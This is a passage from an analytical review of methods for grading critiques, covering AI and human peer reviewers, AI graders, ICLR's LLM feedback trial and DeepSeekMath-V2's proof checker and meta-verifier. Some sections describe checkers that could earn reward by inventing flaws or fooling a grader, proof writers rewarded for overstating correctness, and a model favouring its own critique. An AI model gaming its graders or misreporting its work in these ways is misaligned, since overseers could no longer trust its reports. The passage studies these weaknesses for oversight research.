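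3. *Evidence.* Do evidence or concrete reasoning support the main point well enough?

Graders skip the last two questions for an incorrect criticism and the last question for an insignificant one. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the top mark for significance and has enough evidence.

One of the papers projected future air pollution in China. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the paper did not correct for its climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. This bias is real, and ignoring it could have been a serious flaw, but eight lines of the manuscript describe how the authors adjusted the models' output to match measurements from 2012 to 2017. The criticism therefore failed at the first question. The critic's quotation from the paper did not help the scientist grade the criticism, because the scientist had to find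 a passage that the critic had missed.

### Agreement on 908 criticisms

Two scientists independently graded all the criticisms of 27 papers. Only the criticisms that both scientists passed went on to the next question, so the number falls with each question.

| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
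| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates that agreement differently. On average, each scientist rejected about 11% of the criticisms as incorrect, so kappa puts chance agreement at 80% (0.89² + 0.11²). AC1 puts it at 20% (2 × 0.89 × 0.11) because it treats most of the shared "correct" answers as real judgements rather than luck.

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same. But a supervisor needs to find the incorrect criticisms, and the scientists often disagreed about those. Both scientists called 36 criticisms incorrect, and they split on another 129. When one scientist called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, compared with only 36% when one called it incorrect.

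It's not clear that splitting the judgement into three questions made it more reliable. The kappas are no higher than the reliability of a single overall mark at NeurIPS, about 0.34, though the measures and the material differ. A fair test would have the same scientists also give each criticism one overall mark. The two scientists gave identical answers to every question for only 49% of the criticisms. They had no training session, and discussing the scale beforehand seemed to help medical editors. The split does show that the scientists disagreed most over how much a correct criticism matters.

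The form of the criticism may matter more than the number of questions. When one scientist rejected an AI-written criticism as incorrect, the other agreed 54% of the time, compared with 20% for human-written criticisms. The AI reviewers had to state one main point and quote the passages it was based on, while the human referees wrote however they liked. If that explains the difference, supervisors should require critics to use a similar format.

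### AI reviewers against human referees

After grading a paper's criticisms, the scientists also picked its best and worst human reviewer. The table gives averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
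| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant, so all three models scored higher than the top-rated human on the combined measure. GPT-5.2's lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but the other two models' leads could be. These models are about a year old, so current ones may well do better.

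Percentages favour short lists, however. The human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and the AI reviews 4.2. A referee who also points out a few typos and makes small requests lowers the share of fully positive criticisms, while the AI reviewers had instructions to report only significant problems. Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms per AI review as a stricter bar for the AI, but it probably made a high percentage easier to reach. In total, the scientists gave the top-rated humans 544 fully positive grades and GPT-5.2 259. GPT-5.2 could hardly have matched the human total under that limit, but an author would still have received about twice as much good criticism from the human.

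This may be why the scientists were less impressed by GPT-5.2's reviews as a whole. They judged that its reviews matched or exceeded the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and that each of the other two models' did so in about 30%. Kim and colleagues think this confirms the grades for single criticisms, because GPT-5.2 comes first on both measures. But if GPT-5.2's reviews were better than the top-rated human's, we would expect them to match or exceed the human's more than half the time. The scientists may have given reviewers credit for the number of good criticisms, which a percentage doesn't reflect.

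The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, and this may have biased them in either direction. The models' training data may have included some of the published papers, or even the published referee reports.

### Recurring mistakes

The scientists could add written comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about AI weaknesses into 16 kinds. They attribute most of the incorrect criticisms to three of these:

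- *Not knowing a field's conventions (54 comments).* GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. Researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep that material internal.
- *Excessive demands (46 comments).* Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of brain disorders used gene data from healthy donors. A scientist agreed that this was accurate, but said that the authors had no realistic way to fix it.
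- *Calling something missing when it is there (37 comments).* The air pollution criticism is one example. In another, Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that an MRI paper did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because that part had no subheading. Kim and colleagues think the models lose details when they summarise long files to save space.

These three kinds make up 53% of the comments, but we can't infer from that what share of the incorrect criticisms each one caused. The comments were optional, and many in the first two groups concern criticisms that were true but too severe.

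The first kind of mistake is especially hard for an outsider to notice. Claude Opus 4.5 called an ecology paper's models weak because the factors they tested explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The scientist who graded this criticism considered 36% impressive for the field, but a non-ecologist might well have agreed with Claude.

Some scientists praised the AI reviewers for work that referees rarely do. One was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its source code and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. The scientist doesn't regularly check code because it takes too long.

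### Overlap between AI reviewers

To measure how often reviewers repeat each other, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms of the same paper. A pair matched if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. After correcting for GPT-5.4's error rate, they estimate that 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% from two human reviewers and 5% from a human and an AI reviewer.

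Part of that gap comes from the length of the lists. If two reviewers share two criticisms, 2 of 16 pairs match (12.5%) when each makes four criticisms, but only 2 of 81 (2.5%) when each makes nine. Multiplying each group's match rate by its average list length gives a rough correction. By this estimate, an AI criticism has about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a human criticism has about 0.3 in another human's, so AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as much as people do, rather than six or seven times.

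Despite this overlap, the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and 59% of the fully positive ones. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct.

Kim and colleagues also simulated panels of three reviewers and counted the fully positive criticisms that only one reviewer on the panel had made. Panels of three humans produced 3.9 of these per paper, as did panels of two humans and one AI. Panels of three AIs produced 1.8.

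### The cost of expert grades

Grading all the criticisms of a paper takes about as long as reviewing the paper. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of grades, each covering one paper, or 4.3 hours per set. (An appendix gives an average of about three hours per paper, which would total only 327 hours.) According to *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey-based study of what peer review costs, a first review takes a median of 4 hours and costs $179 in wages. In a poll by SciPinion, a company that organises panels of scientific experts, 41% of reviewers said they typically spend 2 to 4 hours on a review and 31% said 4 to 8.

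A set covered up to six reviews, so the scientists spent about 43 minutes per review, or just over seven minutes per criticism. That is much less than it takes to write a review, which is consistent with the argument that critiques are easy to check. But the scientists read each paper only once to grade all the reviews in its set. A supervisor grading a single critique would have to do the same reading, and might save little time compared with judging the work directly.

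The study used about $21,000 of scientists' time, at the roughly $45 an hour implied by the median time and cost of a review. Grading one AI review cost about $23, while generating one can cost less than $1. Experts are also hard to recruit. Journal editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, nearly twice as many as in 2018, according to Silverchair, a publishing technology company.

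### What the grades leave out

The scientists graded only the criticisms that reviewers had made, so the study, unlike a test with planted flaws, can't show how many flaws all the reviewers missed.

The limit of five criticisms also makes it unclear how many more flaws the AI reviewers could have found, and how many false criticisms they would have added. Kim and colleagues later raised the limit to 15 for the newer GPT-5.4. It then made an average of 7.4 criticisms per paper, up from 3.6, and raised 42% of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms, up from 27%. The share of its criticisms that were valid didn't fall, but an AI grader, not scientists, judged their validity.

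### An automatic grader

The AI grader is part of PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from 78 of the papers so that they could test new models without another 469 hours of expert work. It calculates two numbers:

- *Precision* is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the AI grader calls fully positive.
- *Recall* is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes.

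With a limit of five criticisms, GPT-5.4 had 94% precision and 27% recall. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best balance of the twelve models tested, with 75% precision and 38% recall.

To justify using an AI grader, Kim and colleagues compared three models' grades with the scientists' grades on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had graded. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the first scientist.

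| Grader | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scientist | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

The models look nearly as good as a second scientist, but that is a low standard here. A grader that called every criticism correct would agree with a scientist about 89% of the time on average, even though it would never catch a false one.

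GPT-5.4 rejected 23 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected as incorrect. It also wrongly rejected 41 of the 743 that both had accepted, typically because it dismissed a whole criticism when the paper answered only part of it.

GPT-5.4 accepted 13 false criticisms, including the one about air pollution. Kim and colleagues think that criticism's technical language was persuasive. But GPT-5.4's stated reason was about ageing figures and a faulty confidence interval, so it may have mixed up two criticisms. Kim and colleagues also argue that GPT-5.4 was more lenient toward AI-written criticisms. It accepted 10 of the 25 false AI-written ones and 3 of the 11 false human-written ones, but these numbers are too small to confirm this.

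A more practical test is whether the AI grader can improve a set of reviews. In the simulated panels, Kim and colleagues removed every criticism that GPT-5.4 did not rate fully positive. For three AI reviewers, the share of criticisms that the scientists rated fully positive rose only from 59% to 63%, because the filter removed almost as many good criticisms as bad ones. For three human reviewers, that share rose from 43% to 55%, but the number of fully positive and unique criticisms per paper fell from 3.9 to 1.9.

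The benchmark's precision scores are therefore probably too generous. The AI grader gives GPT-5.2 a score of 89%, while the scientists rated 60% of its criticisms fully positive. The figures are 75% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% and 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used new reviews and four fewer papers, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. The gap also varies by model, so even a ranking by precision may be unreliable.

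### The AAAI-26 survey

It is cheaper to get grades from people who are already reading the reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-generated and at least two human reviews. GPT-5 wrote the AI reviews in several stages, for less than $1 per paper, and gave no scores or recommendations. Authors and committee members could then rate, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with statements about a review as a whole.

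Across 5,834 responses, respondents favoured the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points they had not considered (0.61). But they thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (0.38), contained more technical errors (0.22) and made slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

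Both studies suggest that AI reviewers have a problem with accuracy, but they seem to conflict over whether AI reviewers focus too much on minor issues. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated AI criticisms as more significant than human ones. That study's limit of five criticisms probably explains much of the apparent conflict, because AAAI's system wrote long reviews and respondents complained about their length.

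The survey is weaker evidence about validity, since respondents could call a review accurate without checking any particular criticism. They were volunteers, and there was only about one response for every 11 AI reviews. Authors tend to rate reviews lower when they recommend rejection, so the AI reviews may have benefited from making no recommendation. The length of the AI reviews may also have raised some ratings, despite the complaints.

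The mix of raters also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though neither group preferred the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members, which suggests that both groups had it. But the pooled differences, such as the 0.67 points for technical errors, are not a good guide to its strength.

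Of the committee members who responded, 49.4% said the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt without the separate stages, but no human reviewers took the same test. The stage that looked for problems with a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted errors of that kind, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system dropped some flaws it had already found. An AI model planted the errors, and another model call judged whether the reviews had caught them.

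## Does feedback on reviews improve them?

Grading critiques only helps a supervisor if the grades lead to better critiques. When editors at a medical journal sent reviewers written feedback on their reports, the reviewers didn't improve. By contrast, at a machine learning conference, many reviewers revised their reviews after an AI system commented on them, and in a blinded comparison, readers usually preferred the revised versions. But the system mostly asked for more specific comments, and nobody measured whether the reviewers found more flaws.

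### Written feedback from editors

*Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two randomised trials at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Reviewers in the control groups received the other reviewers' reports on the same paper, without scores, and the editor's decision letter. The other groups received written feedback on their own reviews. The trials measured the change in the ratings editors gave each reviewer on the journal's usual 1 to 5 scale. These editors didn't know who was in the trials.

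| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' median rating beforehand | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
| Feedback | Minimal | More extensive and supportive |
| Reviewers randomised | 51 | 127 |
| Reviewers with enough data to analyse | 35 | 95 |
| Average change with feedback | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Average change without feedback | +0.16 | +0.12 |

In both trials, the reviewers who got feedback did slightly worse than those who didn't, though chance could easily explain the differences. Based on the published confidence intervals, the effect of feedback was probably between −0.8 and +0.3 points in the first trial and between −0.4 and +0.3 in the second, so feedback is unlikely to have raised ratings much.

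Reviewers could get usefully better at finding flaws even if the ratings of their reviews rise only slightly, as happened in the BMJ training trial by Schroter and colleagues. Callaham and colleagues had no planted flaws to count, so they could not test for this directly.

The reviewers also had little chance to learn. The 35 in the first trial wrote 182 reviews, or about five each. A few notes didn't improve the reviews of these busy volunteers, but feedback might still improve an AI critic. A developer can train one on thousands of graded critiques.

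More personal help did no better. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers at the same journal with some of its best senior reviewers for their first three papers. Over the whole study, the mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 and the control group 3.4. The new reviewers contacted their mentors an average of only 2.6 times during those three reviews. Houry and colleagues suspect that people need prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to try again, whereas most journals send a little feedback long after the reviewer has stopped thinking about the paper.

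### Training, checklists and extra reviewers

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined 22 randomised trials from medical journals. The table gives effects in standard deviations so that trials with different scales can be compared.

| Intervention | Comparisons found | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, mentoring or feedback | 5 | Quality of the review | No improvement |
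| Hiding the authors' names from reviewers | 6 | Quality of the review | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) |
| Telling reviewers that others will see their names | 7 | Quality of the review | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Giving reviewers a checklist | 2 | Quality of the revised paper | 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61) |
| Adding a statistical reviewer | 2 | Quality of the revised paper | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.98) |

The biggest gain came from adding a reviewer with different expertise rather than trying to improve the existing ones. But both trials of statistical reviewers took place at one Spanish journal and covered only 105 papers. They also measured a different outcome, how fully and clearly a paper described its research, so a well-described but badly designed study could score highly.

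The result for training is uncertain too. The trials varied a lot, and four of the five comparisons, including both by Callaham and colleagues, had a high risk of bias because of missing data. Bruce and colleagues also question whether editors' routine ratings are a valid outcome. A later review of ten trials, *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review* (Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues, 2023), still found that training may make little or no difference. Tailoring the feedback doesn't seem to be enough either. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a trial with grant reviewers, found that individual reports improved agreement on scores no more than a general report did.

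### An AI system that comments on reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, tried much faster feedback in 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system could post private comments on it, which the reviewer could use to revise the review or ignore. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. This put about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews in the feedback group.

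The system looked for three kinds of problem:

- *Vague comments.* If a reviewer wrote that some results "may be somewhat brittle", the system would ask why, and what the authors could do about it.
- *Mistaken comments.* If a reviewer asked for something that was already in the paper, the system would quote the passage and ask whether it answered the question.
- *Unprofessional comments.* If a reviewer called the authors unfit for research, the system would ask for a comment on the work instead.

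It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several roles:

1. Two copies of the model separately read the paper and the review and drafted feedback.
2. An aggregator merged the two lists.
3. A further critic checked the feedback. It had instructions to verify every quotation and factual claim, fix or delete anything false, and remove nitpicks.
4. A formatter paired each piece of feedback with the reviewer's comment.
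5. Four automatic tests checked that the feedback did more than praise the reviewer, was addressed to the reviewer rather than the authors, added something to the original comment, and had the right format.

If the feedback failed a test, the system started again. After a second failure, it posted nothing. The whole process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

Thakkar and colleagues say that the automatic tests reduced the risk of invented claims, but none of the four tests checks whether the feedback is true. The critic in step 3 was meant to check that, but it was the same model that had drafted the feedback, so it might have made the same mistakes.

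The system avoided many such mistakes by rarely saying that a reviewer was wrong. It could do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper, so the vast majority of its feedback asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific.

### How many reviewers revised

Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it. The system classified another 2,692 as not needing any, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests. So 15.7% of the selected reviews received no feedback. Thakkar and colleagues give this figure as 7.9%, but that is the share of all reviews at the conference.

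Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. These percentages have different bases, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, also points out. The control group includes reviews that the system would not have commented on. If we count every review selected for feedback and assume that nobody revised the ones that received none, the revision rate is 22.4%. That is still 13 points above the control group, so the feedback caused many revisions.

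Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted about two thirds of the suggestions they received, according to another Claude-based check that Thakkar and colleagues compared with their own labels. Reviewers overall adopted about 18%.

Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Feedback caused only part of that growth, because people who choose to revise would often have added something anyway. Averaged over everyone, reviews grew by 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group, so being selected for feedback added about 14 words. The control group's growth came mostly from the 9.4% who revised, which works out to roughly 50 to 75 words each. The feedback therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting more people to revise, and less by making each revision longer.

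### Were the revised reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a blog post for the conference, Zou and Thakkar report that feedback improved review quality "in 89% of the cases", which makes the result sound much broader than it is. Only 23.6% of the reviewers who received feedback adopted any of it. Even if 89% of their reviews improved, that would be about 21% of all the reviews that received feedback.

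The comparison also lacks a control group of people who revise their reviews without feedback. Their reviews would presumably improve too. A fairer test would compare their before-and-after versions in the same way and check whether the preference for the revised versions was weaker.

Length may also have helped, as it did in the NeurIPS padding trial. It probably doesn't explain an 89% preference by itself, because the padded reviews in that trial came out ahead only 64% of the time. But each NeurIPS grader saw just one version of a review, and a mild preference for longer reviews would show up more consistently when a grader sees both versions side by side. Thakkar and colleagues cite the NeurIPS finding as a reason to use AI models to evaluate reviews, but they don't adjust their own comparison for length.

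The effects on the rest of the process were small:

| Outcome | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of authors' replies | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewers' responses to them | 116 words | 110 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of engagement and suggest that clearer reviews were easier to answer. That is plausible, but authors may also have written more because the reviews asked for more. Feedback had no significant effect on the average change in scores.

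The difference in acceptance rates wasn't statistically significant either. Even a significant difference wouldn't show whether the reviews had improved. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw makes acceptance less likely and one who withdraws a mistaken objection makes it more likely, so the effects of better reviewing could cancel out.

### More specific, but more correct?

The system was designed not to suggest new ideas for a review, so if a reviewer overlooked an error in a proof, the feedback wouldn't mention it. The system gave no feedback on 2,692 reviews because it rated them clear and polite enough, but any of them could have missed the paper's worst flaw.

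A request for detail can still lead a reviewer to do more work. One reviewer wrote only that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the system asked why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had gone beyond the assumption and asked the authors to discuss how they might do the same. This gave the authors, and anyone grading the review, something specific to check.

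Other revisions added less. A reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification, and the system offered two sample questions about extending it to other tasks. The reviewer pasted both into the review unchanged. This gave the authors clearer questions to answer but added no evidence that the narrow focus was a flaw.

The feedback could even weaken a criticism. The system's instructions include a sample comment in which a reviewer rejects one of a paper's assumptions and names a dataset that seems to contradict it. The recommended feedback tells the reviewer to ask the authors for evidence "rather than simply disagreeing". But the reviewer had already given a counterexample, which is more useful to a grader than a request for evidence.

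Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that the changes were mostly to presentation. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had used the tool. Among the 19 who described their revisions, the most common change was adding explanations or examples, followed by clearer wording and more concrete advice. One wrote, "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Several who left their reviews unchanged said the suggestions were redundant or concerned only their phrasing.

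The survey isn't representative, since 57% of respondents said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. Chen and colleagues also found that more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, possibly because they had less to fix or were more stubborn.

Specificity is still useful, since specific critiques should be easier to grade even if they aren't more accurate. To find out whether feedback also helps reviewers catch more flaws, researchers could plant errors in papers, as the BMJ did, then repeat the trial and count how many of those errors each review catches before and after revision.

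### Four people supervise an AI's critique

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that nobody's critique should influence a decision until someone else has checked it. In one version, an AI model writes a critique without a score, and people assess the critique and then score the paper themselves.

They tried this on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote the critique, and four supervisors independently assessed it: two AI security researchers, a machine learning researcher and a PhD student working on the security of language models. All four said this was easier than conventional reviewing. Three thought it improved the quality of their output, and one thought it reduced the quality.

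Reading the paper was optional for the supervisors, and two did. One of them was the supervisor who thought quality had suffered and worried that the AI's critique might be biased or insufficiently checked. The two who never opened the paper both thought quality had improved, but they couldn't see what the critique had missed. The task may have been easier partly because they skipped reading the paper, which is the hardest part.

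The four supervisors scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four supervisors had read the same critique, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its long list of strengths and weaknesses may have pulled their scores towards the middle. If so, their closer agreement is only weak evidence that the scores were right.

Wang and colleagues also work out when the scheme would save labour. If a full review takes time F and supervising a critique takes time S, four conventional reviews take 4F. Their full design has two human reviews, which an AI checks, and one AI critique, which two people check. The people's time is then

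2F + 2S

which is less than 4F whenever S is less than F. With invented times of four hours for a review and one for supervision, the total falls from 16 hours to 10. If people did all the reviewing and all the checking, it would rise to 20.

The pilot's only support for the assumption that S is less than F is the supervisors' impressions, since nobody reported how long supervision took. The pilot also compares supervising a critique with writing a full review, not with reading the paper and judging it directly. Four people are too few to settle even whether supervising is easier than writing a review. If only half of all reviewers found it easier, all four people in a group that size would still say so one time in 16. The experienced conference official who made the final decision found the new process neither easier nor harder.

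ChatGPT also graded critiques in the pilot. It flagged at least one problem in each of the four original human reviews but none in its own critique. Its critique may have been better, but Wang and colleagues think the model may have favoured its own work. They recommend using one evaluator to write critiques and a different one to check them.

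## A model that grades proof checkers: DeepSeekMath-V2

The AI feedback at ICLR made reviews more specific, but nobody measured whether it made them more correct. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described a system that targets correctness directly. One model checks mathematical proofs, and a second model grades those checks. The grades serve as rewards in training, and the checker seems to have invented fewer flaws as a result. But the second model grades only the flaws that the checker reports. When the checker reports none, the system relies on repeating the check many times, and later experiments show that repeated checks often miss the same error.

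### Right scores for invented reasons

Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that many proof problems have no final answer to compare. They therefore trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier and which this section calls the checker. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds, and gives the proof one of three scores:

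- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

The training problems came from 17,503 competition problems on the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them on the same scale. At first, the checker's reward was R_format × R_score. R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert's score is s and the checker's is s′, then

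R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward doesn't depend on which flaws the checker lists. Shao and colleagues realised that a checker could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n. A submitted proof calculates the values for n = 1, 2 and 3 (0, 6 and 24) and concludes that the pattern continues. An expert scores it 0 because three cases don't prove the rest. The checker also scores it 0, but its stated reason is that 3³ − 3 is 25, which is false. It still earns the same reward as a checker that identifies the real gap.

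Because there are only three possible scores, a checker can do well without finding an error. It could learn that short proofs with few equations tend to get a 0, and then invent an error to justify the score.

### Grading the analysis

To fix this, DeepSeek added a grader for the checker's analyses:

1. The team trained a first checker on scores alone.
2. Experts read its analyses and graded them 0, 0.5 or 1.
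3. Reinforcement learning trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades and explain what was wrong with an analysis.
4. The checker then trained further with the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta, as part of its reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis gets an R_meta of 0 if none of the flaws it reports are real, and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it misstates something or its score doesn't fit the flaws it found. The table applies these rules to five possible analyses of the n³ − n proof, assuming each has the right format.

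| What the checker reports | Its score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented arithmetic error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The invented error and the real gap | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The real gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real gap, treated as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the checker misses a fatal flaw and still gets full marks from the meta-verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 deliberately instructs the meta-verifier to treat a clean verdict as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. R_meta therefore measures validity but not coverage, and only the expert's score penalises the checker for missing the flaw.

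Rewarding a checker for matching the expert's score only partly encourages it to find every error. If a proof has five fatal errors, a checker that names one of them and gives a 0 earns the full reward. Its critique is enough to reject the proof, but repairing the proof would require knowing about the other four errors too.

On proofs held out from training, the average grade for the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. If these grades are right, the analyses became much more valid. But the meta-verifier that assigned the grades was also used to train the checker, so the average could also have risen because the checker learned to phrase false complaints in a way that the meta-verifier accepts. Testing on new proofs doesn't rule this out, because the meta-verifier would make the same mistakes on those.

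The checker could also have raised its average by reporting fewer flaws, since a verdict of no flaws normally gets a 1. This is less worrying because its scoring would probably have become less accurate. Expert grades of analyses from before and after the change would show how much validity improved, but Shao and colleagues report no such test.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also says that checking reported flaws is easier than finding flaws from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. That is the main hope behind grading critiques, but the paper gives no figures comparing the two tasks.

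### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The team next used the checker to train a model that writes proofs. When this writer had to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the checker's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, calculated as R_score × R_meta, but using the checker's score in place of the expert's.

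| Checker's view of the proof | Writer's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| Minor error | Names the minor error | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor error | Correct | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Names the fatal error | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Correct | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Reporting a flaw that the checker also finds always raises the writer's reward. But the weight of 0.24 is too small for the writer to gain by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws.

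But R_Z can favor calling a proof correct even when the writer estimates that it is probably wrong, because the writer can't reliably identify the error. Suppose the writer estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of being fatally flawed, and that it has a 50% chance of correctly naming the flaw if there is one. Calling the proof correct earns an average R_Z of 0.4, while calling it flawed earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenAI's early critics, which could detect more flaws than they could describe.

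"Honest" here also means agreeing with the checker. If the writer reports a fatal flaw that the checker missed, the reward drops from 1 to 0.76. The writer's instructions warn, "If you cheat, we will know", but this is true only of flaws the checker finds.

### Labelling proofs without experts

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek gradually automated their work. First, the checker produced several analyses of each proof to help the experts find flaws. Then the team removed the experts from the procedure, except for unclear cases:

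1. The checker analyses the same proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses it m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives step 2, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

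Suppose 61 of 64 analyses find nothing wrong and three give the proof a 0. A majority vote would call the proof correct, but DeepSeek's procedure labels it 0 if k is 2 and the meta-verifier confirms two of the three. This is an advantage of grading critiques over counting verdicts, because a few analyses can outweigh all the others if they found an error the others missed.

In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't give the rate of agreement or the values of n, m and k.

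The weak point is step 4. The meta-verifier checks every reported flaw, but nothing checks an analysis that reports no flaws. A flawed proof can get a 1 because every analysis missed the flaw, or because one analysis found it and the meta-verifier wrongly dismissed it. The next checker then trains on that label and learns to accept the flaw.

### What 64 clean checks prove

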